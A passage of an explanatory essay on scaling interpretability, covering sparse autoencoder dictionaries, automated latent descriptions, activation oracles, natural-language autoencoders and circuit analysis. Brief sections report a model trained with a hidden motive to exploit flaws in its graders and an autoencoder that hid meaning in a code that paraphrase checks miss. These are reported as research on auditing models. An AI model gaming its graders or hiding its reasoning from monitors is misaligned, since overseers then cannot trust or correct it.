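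Even these figures may be too low. Each token activates k latents, so the average latent is active k × tokens / n times during training. This number falls as n^(−0.35), so a latent in a dictionary ten times larger gets fewer than half as many examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue, because latents would eventually get almost no training signal. If the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to n, training ten times as many latents takes 100 times as much compute. Reusing stored activations might save some of the work of producing new ones, but repeated data has diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) includes these diminishing returns in its model of how dictionary width and the diversity of activations interact.

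### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Instead of fixing k, they penalized latents for being active, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

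| Latents in dictionary | Dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Gao and colleagues used a different starting point for training and added a penalty to keep latents alive. Only 7 percent of their 16 million latents were dead, so their dictionary had more live latents than the one with 34 million in total. Some latents counted as dead may just be rare, since one that is active once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 percent chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million.

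To see which concepts had a latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt naming each concept and took the five latents most active at the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description identified the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

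Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

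By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion live latents, about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If Sonnet's dictionaries follow the same cost pattern as GPT-4's, that would take about 1,500 times as much compute, or 7,000 times if tokens have to grow in proportion to latents. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of all the features in that one layer. With current methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. They have no estimate of the total and aren't sure that "all the features" is the right way to think about it.

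A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. It is unclear whether a concept needs to be common in Sonnet's training data or in the dictionary's to get its own latent, because the two datasets were very similar.

These results suggest why larger models would have more features, although they come from a single model, Sonnet, and don't compare sizes. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If concepts follow the same law, a model that learns concepts ten times rarer learns about ten times as many concepts in total. A larger model's improvement on obscure facts could therefore come with a large increase in features.

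### When one feature becomes several latents

The San Francisco latents show why a larger dictionary doesn't simply reveal more of a fixed list. As the dictionary grew, one latent for the city split into eleven narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also added a group of earthquake latents with no equivalent nearby in the smallest. But the number of San Francisco latents depends on how finely the dictionary divides the subject, and there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing. Leask and colleagues made this claim more generally in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*.

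Chanin and colleagues studied a related problem, feature absorption, in 2024. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for Australian cities and another for Canberra. If both are active on the word "Canberra", they take up two of the k places. If the Canberra latent's direction already includes the direction for Australian cities, one place is enough, so training favors that solution. The general latent is then active on Sydney and Melbourne but not on Canberra.

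Someone using that latent to detect Australian cities would miss the capital, even if the model has a single direction that works for all of them. Absorption therefore causes a mismatch between latents and features even when the model's own features are clear-cut. A larger dictionary has more specific latents, so this can happen in more cases.

Latents can also respond to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, didn't fit a single concept well enough. They think better methods and larger dictionaries might fix this. For now, some latents stand for several features and some features are spread over several latents, so counting latents misses some features and counts others more than once.

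### Features that form curves and surfaces

Splitting and absorption are problems even if every feature is a single direction, but some features may have more dimensions. A model might, for example, arrange the months of the year around a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Although the circle is one feature, the autoencoders kept lowering their loss by covering it with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. The loss leveled off only after they had used dozens of latents.

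To see what this does to a whole dictionary, they treated training as a problem of dividing up N latents. Feature i is active with frequency p_i and gets n_i latents, which leave a loss of L_i(n_i) on that feature. Training then chooses the n_i to

minimize Σ p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N

If each feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for it and a second adds nothing. The best use of N latents is then to give one to each of the N most common features. The number of latents equals the number of features captured, and as N grows, features appear in order of frequency, much as the concepts did in Sonnet.

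With curves and surfaces, the loss on a feature may instead keep falling as n_i^(−β). Suppose the features' frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)). In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went, so p_i × n_i^(−β−1) must be the same for every feature. This gives

n_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

When β is smaller than α, the number of latents per feature falls so steeply with rank that most latents go to a few common features. The number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would cover only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where one feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the curved one.

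Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a model's features. In another experiment, the points varied in distance from the center as well as in direction, and the loss leveled off early. If real features have that shape, curves and surfaces may distort the count only slightly. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) proposes that, at each layer, the shape of the activations predicts how a dictionary's error falls with size.

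### Error that larger dictionaries leave behind

Researchers sometimes call the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to capture "dark matter". Michaud and colleagues mention two possible explanations for it. There may be an enormous number of very rare features, or the activations may contain structure that a sparse autoencoder can't represent properly. If the first is right, there could be a true number of features, far larger than the number in any dictionary so far. If the second is right, adding latents wouldn't complete the count, because part of what the model represents isn't made of separate directions.

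An error that falls extremely slowly looks constant over any range of sizes that researchers can test, so the constant 0.199 in the GPT-4 formula doesn't clearly favor the second explanation. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility of unstructured noise, which would produce the same pattern but contain no features.

There is good evidence that larger models hold more features, but only weak evidence of how many more. Even if a model has no single correct number of features, comparing two models could still be informative. The ratio between their counts would be unaffected if splitting, absorption and curved features inflated both by the same factor, but nobody has shown that they do. For example, a large model might represent dates more precisely than a small one, and so need more latents to cover the same circle.

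### Dictionaries for newer open models

Published dictionaries now cover many open models, but a dictionary's size mostly reflects design decisions. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covered Google's Gemma 2 family with more than 400 dictionaries. Together they have over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap, and training the dictionaries took more than 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

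*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It used the same widths at every size, from about 16,000 to a million latents, and the same targets for how many should be active. This makes the release well suited to repeating the GPT-4 comparison on open models, by checking how the error changes with model size at a fixed width and sparsity. The equal widths aren't evidence that the five models have the same number of features.

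Adding up latents across layers would also count some features more than once. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from different layers, they found latents in separate layers that represented roughly the same concept. A feature that persists through the residual stream can therefore be counted many times, and larger models usually have more layers where it can recur.

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released dictionaries for seven models. Each dense model's dictionaries have 16 times as many latents as its residual stream has dimensions. That gives about 32,000 latents per layer for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 80,000 for the 27-billion one, or about 0.8 million and 5.2 million across all layers. Because the ratio is fixed, these totals depend only on the models' widths and depths.

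The same rule gives only 32,000 latents per layer for a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, because its residual stream is no wider than the 2-billion-parameter model's. The Qwen team also released dictionaries four times as wide for this model, to capture finer features. Neither dictionary size is an estimate of how many features a layer contains.

### Carrying features from a small model to a large one

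If a large model keeps most of a small model's features, researchers shouldn't have to find them all again. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this with an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds an offset:

h_large ≈ A h_small + c

Here h_small and h_large are the two models' activations on the same text. Once researchers have fitted A and c, a direction d in the small model corresponds to the direction Ad in the large one. Chen and colleagues used such maps to move whole dictionaries between models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models learn similar representation spaces. Probes and steering vectors also worked well after the move. The similarity isn't uniform, since features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for the structure of text.

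Training a dictionary on the larger model can start from a transferred one, which reduced the compute for training runs by up to 50 percent. This saving is useful but small compared with how fast compute grows with dictionary size. If compute rises as n^1.65, where n is the dictionary size, halving the compute needed lets the same budget train a dictionary only about 1.5 times as large.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that latents from smaller models can predict what larger models will do, which might help people oversee large models with less compute. This is weaker evidence of shared features, because a small model could predict a larger one's answer from the question alone, without representing the question the same way.

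Transfer also works only for features the small model has. A matrix can't produce more independent directions than its input has dimensions, so a map from a 2,048-dimensional stream to a 4,096-dimensional one reaches at most half of the larger stream's dimensions. Further training can find features in the other half, as well as rare concepts the small model never learned, but the transferred dictionary doesn't help find these additional features, which are why the larger model's dictionary is larger.

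## Whether stronger explainer models keep pace with the number of features

Each latent in a dictionary of 16 million is an unlabeled direction, and somebody has to work out what it responds to. People can't do this by hand at that scale, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. How hard a large model is to interpret therefore depends partly on whether explainer models improve, and get cheaper, as fast as the number of features grows.

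### How one model describes another

The standard method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and recorded each neuron's activations. GPT-4 read the 20 passages that activated a neuron most and wrote a short description of what they shared. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

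Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, only about 0.3 percent of the 307,200 neurons described. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability* that scores rise slowly as the explainer gets larger but "plummet" as the subject model gets larger.

These scores may understate how well explainers are keeping up, because they are for neurons, and the average neuron doesn't get cleaner as models grow. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no explainer can describe it well in one short phrase. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to describe, by writing a description, adjusting the direction to fit it, and repeating. In one layer, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that increase is guaranteed, because the procedure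 optimizes the score. Still, the increase suggests that the low scores had as much to do with the neurons as with GPT-4.

### Describing latents

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to sparse autoencoder latents. The explainer, usually Llama 3.1 70B, gets 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. The paper also replaced simulation with tests that need less compute. In "detection", a scorer model uses the description to predict which whole passages activate the latent. In "fuzzing", the scorer gets passages with certain words marked and predicts whether the marks fit the description. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both.

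This table gives the median scores for descriptions from different explainers:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The gains from a stronger explainer seem to level off at about human performance. But Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have lowered Claude's score, and the human described only 100 latents. Describing latents instead of neurons raised the fuzzing score more than using a larger explainer did. It added at least 0.11 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B, while going from the 8-billion-parameter explainer to the 70-billion one added 0.06.

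The plateau may mean that the descriptions are already about as good as a short phrase can be, or that the tests are too easy for a better description to score higher.

### Descriptions that are too broad

The tests are probably too easy, because descriptions that are far too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of "stop" as a description of a feature that is active only on "don't stop" and "can't stop". An invented example shows why this gets worse as dictionaries grow. Suppose one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", and one random passage in 500 contains "stop". A researcher tests the broad description on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones. It gets all of the first group and nearly all of the second right, for an accuracy of 99.9 percent, even though nine out of ten passages with "stop" don't activate the feature.

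Suppose a larger dictionary splits this latent into ten narrower ones, each active on one "stop" in a hundred. The same description still scores 99.9 percent on each, although it is wrong about 99 of every 100 passages containing "stop". On a harder test, in which the inactive passages also contain "stop", it would score 50 percent.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 0.76 for one of 131,000. The higher score may mean that narrower latents are easier to describe, but it may also come from the test, because random passages become easier to rule out as latents get narrower.

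EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, suggested drawing the inactive passages from latents with similar directions. Paulo and colleagues cite evidence that many descriptions don't distinguish between such latents. An earlier audit of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions, and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

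Showing the explainer different passages doesn't fully solve the problem. One latent's strongest activations suggested that it was about buffers that separate or protect things. Passages from its whole range of activity showed that it also responds to "buff" and "Buffy", and a description that included these words scored higher. But for a latent about food and leftovers, the wider sample led the explainer to write a vague description about prepositions and articles. That description scored 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.89 for the one based on the strongest activations.

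*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that tests its descriptions of a latent. The agent writes several candidate descriptions, designs texts to tell them apart, and revises them according to how the latent responds. The paper reports that the resulting descriptions are clearly more accurate than those from earlier methods. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains the explainer on feedback from activations, and argues that the main difficulty is now describing features accurately rather than finding them.

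### The cost of describing everything

The total cost of describing a dictionary is roughly

total cost = number of latents × cost per latent

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions for a million latents would cost $200. That may be low, since 40 passages of 32 tokens would cost about $440 per million latents at the token prices implied by their scoring costs. Either way, checking a description costs much more than writing it. The next table extends their estimates for Llama 3.1 70B, with 100 test passages per latent, to the 16 million latents of the GPT-4 dictionary and to a billion:

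| Task | 1 million latents | 16 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write descriptions | $200 | $3,200 | $200,000 |
| Score by detection | $5,900 | $94,000 | $5.9 million |
| Score by simulation, cheaper version | $36,000 | $580,000 | $36 million |

Actual costs can be higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, of which $5 went to writing descriptions and $45 to scoring them. At that rate, a million latents would cost about $93,000.

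If the number of latents grows tenfold and the price of running the explainer falls by a factor of f each year, the total returns to its old level after

years = log 10 / log f

That is one year if the price falls tenfold each year, and 3.3 years if it halves each year. Stronger explainers improve scores so little on current tests that researchers can keep using a model of the same quality and benefit from the whole fall in price. They may also save money by choosing a smaller model. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of a million descriptions at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

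Better methods have helped too. EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. That saving would offset a 150-fold increase in latents. But much of it came from replacing simulation with cheaper tests, a switch researchers can make only once.

The cost of describing latents also grows more slowly than the compute needed to find them. By the estimate for GPT-4's dictionaries, finding ten times as many latents takes about 45 times as much compute, but describing them costs only ten times as much. Description costs are therefore unlikely to limit researchers.

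The formula leaves out the compute needed to find examples of rare latents. Across 10 million tokens, 15 percent of the latents in Gemma's 131,000-latent dictionary were never active, and another 15 percent were active at most 200 times. To collect 40 examples of a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, researchers would have to run the subject model on about 40 billion tokens. One run can collect examples for many latents, but it takes more compute as the subject model grows.

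### Using millions of descriptions

Even if descriptions were free, errors would remain a problem. If 95 percent of descriptions were right, which is optimistic, a dictionary of 16 million features would still have 800,000 wrong ones. An explanation that relies on 20 descriptions would have only a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of containing no mistake, assuming errors are independent.

Searching for something rare is harder still. If 100 latents concern deceiving the user, and the explainer wrongly mentions deception in one description out of 10,000, a search returns those 100 along with about 1,600 false matches. Somebody then has to test each match. Reading the whole dictionary at five seconds per description would take one person about 11 years of full-time work, so models will have to read most of the descriptions as well as write them.

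Describing when a component is active also doesn't explain what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. They therefore propose a different test that amplifies a latent and checks whether its description fits the text the model then writes. Latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some latents that look meaningless from their inputs have a clear effect on the output.

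Descriptions of single latents also leave out how they interact. Sixteen million latents form about 128 trillion pairs, and describing every pair at $200 per million pairs would cost about $26 billion. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but a list of descriptions doesn't show which ones do.

### Asking a model about activations

Researchers can also train a language model to read activations directly, without first building a dictionary of features. In LatentQA, introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2024, a model receives another model's activations in place of some of its input and answers questions about them in plain language. The training questions have known answers. For example, the other model may have been told to talk about quantum mechanics, and the question is what it will discuss.

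In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and found that each added kind of training data improved them further. In one test, the subject model had learned to get a user to guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle revealed both the secret word and the aim of the game.

But an oracle may answer correctly without detecting anything about what the subject model is doing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone reading the text could. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to avoid this by testing for knowledge the subject model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

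Oracles also produce made-up answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked their own oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 percent. Huang and colleagues designed predictive concept decoders to reduce made-up answers by making the model answer from a small set of learned concepts instead of the full activation.

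A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), the main subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, needs no questions. It consists of two models that start as copies of the subject model. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a written explanation, and a reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ:

explanation = verbalizer(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(explanation)

Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that make the reconstruction ĥ close to the original activation h. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, because without this step some runs drifted into garbled text. After this step, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

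An NLA can reveal something nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

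The compute an NLA needs depends on how much text researchers examine and how large the subject model is, not on how many features the model has, because an NLA describes whole activations. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens takes about 5 million tokens of explanation. Training can also take a lot of compute, although *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its subject model with little loss. The number of features still affects how complete an explanation can be, because it contains only four or five short snippets and has to leave out most of what a rich activation represents.

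### Results by size, and invented claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is the largest of the three models. The Opus NLA did best on four of five tests of whether explanations recovered known information, but it reconstructed activations less well than the other two throughout training. These results would fit the idea that a larger model's activations contain more to describe, while its verbalizer is better at picking out what matters. However, the three NLAs had different training budgets, and the researchers warn against treating them as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

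The explanations also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

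*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more troubling result. The researchers first trained an NLA on deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Presumably the reconstructor had learned what the false statements stood for, so "dogs" could serve as a code for recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. That test wouldn't catch this kind of code, because a false statement about dogs keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

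Claims about what the subject model believes are even harder to check. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and found that explanations mentioned testing less often, as expected if the explanations reflect the model's belief about being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same change would occur if the activation only encoded how artificial the text looks.

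The explanations can still be useful as leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that they knew had a hidden motive to exploit supposed flaws in the models that graded it. With an NLA, the agent could identify the motive without access to the training data, but a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help.

### Whether a subject model can outgrow its explainer

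One commenter on *New OpenAI Paper*, a discussion of the GPT-4 work, argued that an explainer must be capable enough to give useful descriptions, but needn't be more capable to explain a larger model. A larger model has more parts, but each part may be no more complicated. For example, a latent for Canberra is as easy to describe in a huge model as in a small one.

That probably holds for many latents, but not for those that result from difficult reasoning. Paulo and colleagues point out that describing such a latent by its inputs requires the explainer to approximate the computation that leads up to it. For example, a latent might be active when a step in a proof is invalid. An explainer that can't check proofs couldn't tell the invalid steps from the valid ones, and might call it a latent for mathematics. The latent's effect on the output may be easier to describe, for instance if it makes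 the model write "this does not follow".

NLAs use a copy of the subject as the explainer, so the explainer's ability grows with the subject's. But people must then rely on a model they may not trust to describe itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when its subject would not, because training rewards it for conveying what is in the activation. The NLA trained on bad guesses shows that this reward alone doesn't guarantee true statements.

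No published comparison here settles the question, because the drop in scores for larger subjects was measured on neurons, and the NLAs differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries would allow a better test, since they have the same widths for all five sizes of Gemma 3. Researchers could have one explainer describe latents from all five and score the descriptions on near misses, such as passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the latent. If scores fell as the subject grew, repeating the test with an explainer of a different strength would show whether a stronger explainer could offset the drop.

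## Circuit size and layer depth in larger models

Researchers look for circuits to find out how a model's components work together on a prompt. Larger models have more layers and attention heads to search, but a given behavior doesn't necessarily use more of them.

### Finding a circuit by patching

A standard test case is naming the indirect object. A model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its performance as the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John".

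They then run the model on a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They save one attention head's output from this run and insert it into a run on the first prompt, a technique called activation patching. If the difference in scores falls, the head carries information about which name to choose. For example, if the difference is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, the gap is 6, and a head accounts for a third of it if patching that head lowers the difference from 3 to 1. The inserted output comes from a very similar prompt, so patching is less disruptive than setting the head's output to zero.

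In 2022, Wang and colleagues used patching to find the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. A second group uses this information to make later heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which they copy to the output. To check such a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and see whether the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

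GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12), and Llama-2 70B has 5,120 (80 layers of 64). The number of pairs of heads rises from about 10,000 to about 13 million, and patching each pair would take a separate run of a far larger model. Researchers can avoid this by using gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used a method of this kind. The method takes the same number of passes through the model regardless of model size, but it is less accurate than patching each connection.

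### Chinchilla and Pythia

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of circuit analysis on a large model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has as many layers and heads as Llama-2 70B. The task was to give the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla was right 68 percent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version was right 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, so it had no working circuit to compare with the large model's.

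The existing methods ran on Chinchilla without trouble. Less than 1 percent of its heads and MLPs (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. However, these components cover only the last stage of the circuit, and Lieberum and colleagues left open how the model determines which answer is correct.

The researchers had less success working out what the components do than locating them. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The information these heads use to find the letter fits into a few dimensions, which seem to represent something like "the Nth item in a list". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation only partly predicted what the heads did.

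Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across sizes more directly, using four simple tasks, including the one with John and Mary, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models with 160 million parameters or more named the indirect object in largely the same way, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used. So a researcher who had worked out the circuit in a small model would know what to look for in a larger one.

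Circuits in larger models also had more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. This is limited evidence because Pythia has only six sizes in that range. With six points, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance, and only one of the four tasks, completing a range of years, had a higher correlation. The component counts are also averages over all of training, including early versions of the models that couldn't yet do the tasks.

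### Grouped-query attention

A more recent study attributes the size of circuits mainly to how attention works. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models one at a time, most important first, until performance had fallen by 80 percent. Besides naming the indirect object, he tested factual recall and induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B earlier in the text predicts B the next time A appears. The table gives the number of removals:

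| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 models need far fewer removals at every size. Within Pythia, the number of removals doesn't increase steadily with size. It rises from 22 to 28 for induction, but only two of the models can do that task. The factual recall column uses 84 facts that all three Pythia models recall correctly. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it recalled correctly, the number of removals fell with size, from 135 to 36 to 4.

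Venkatesh attributes the difference between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families to grouped-query attention. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token, and copies values from the tokens whose keys match best. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share them, so removing one set of values disrupts the whole group. Many current models also share keys and values to save memory, and Venkatesh suggests they may therefore be easier to analyze than people assume.

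Sharing also makes the counts hard to compare. Each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers has 28 query heads but only 4 sets of keys and values, or 112 sets in all. If each removal takes out a shared set, six removals affect up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 heads removed from Pythia-6.9B. Those six sets are also 5.4 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total, while 28 heads are only 2.7 percent of Pythia-6.9B's 1,024, so the Qwen circuit isn't smaller by this measure.

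Another problem is that a component can be essential to a task without belonging to its circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for both factual recall and indirect-object identification is in the first layer. Removing all the heads in that layer cuts factual accuracy by 97 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93 percent in the 7-billion one. Every later layer depends on the first, so this may damage the model's processing of text in general without showing how it performs either task. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers, which did no harm. A better control would test whether removing the first-layer head also ruins unrelated tasks.

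Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. He also gave them different styles of prompt for factual recall. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, researchers would need pairs of models that are the same in every other way. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) gives standard and grouped-query attention the same interpretability score, but the scores are one person's judgment and mostly reflect which tools exist.

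Venkatesh also reports a sudden change in Qwen2.5 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with factual recall becoming concentrated in a single head. According to one passage, the smallest model needs eight removals, which would support this, but the results table and another sentence list only one. Removing the first layer's heads cuts the smallest model's accuracy by only 36 percent, which is better evidence for a change.

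### Self-repair

One reason a component can look dispensable under ablation is self-repair, in which other components make up for its loss. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name when the main heads are ablated.

Self-repair can happen even without a backup. Some heads lower the score of a word in the prompt that earlier layers already favor. Suppose one head raises the score of "Mary" by 3, and a later such head then lowers it by 1. If a researcher removes the first head, the later one no longer lowers the score, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3.

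Something similar may have happened in Chinchilla. The two components with the largest direct effects on the answer had much smaller effects once Lieberum and colleagues let the rest of the model respond. They suspected that later layers weaken scores that are too strong, and that backup behavior distorted some of their other results, but tested neither idea. In Pythia-160M, one head stopped copying names partway through training without lasting loss of performance. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair could partly explain this, but left the question for later work.

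None of these studies measured whether self-repair increases with model size. A larger model has more heads that could serve as backups, so an increase seems plausible. If self-repair does increase, removing components one at a time will miss more of the circuit in larger models. Researchers could test this by comparing each head's direct effect with its total effect on one task across all the Pythia sizes.

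### Several circuits for one behavior

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One of these networks computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Both procedures give the right answer for all four possible inputs.

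The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits within it that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Each algorithm matched the network perfectly in more than one place.

These results come from tiny networks, so they don't show how many circuits fit a behavior in a language model. But researchers can check every possible circuit only in tiny networks, because six neurons have 64 possible subsets, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. The standard for language models is also looser, since Tigges and colleagues accepted a circuit that preserved 80 percent of performance. Training a model with few nonzero weights would reduce the number of possible circuits.

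How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers could settle for any explanation that predicts the model's behavior or lets them control it. That may be enough for monitoring a model, but not for removing a dangerous ability, because a second circuit might still produce it.

### Attribution graphs

Patching works best when researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant way. Attribution graphs start from a single prompt and trace features instead of attention heads. Researchers used them to find the multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

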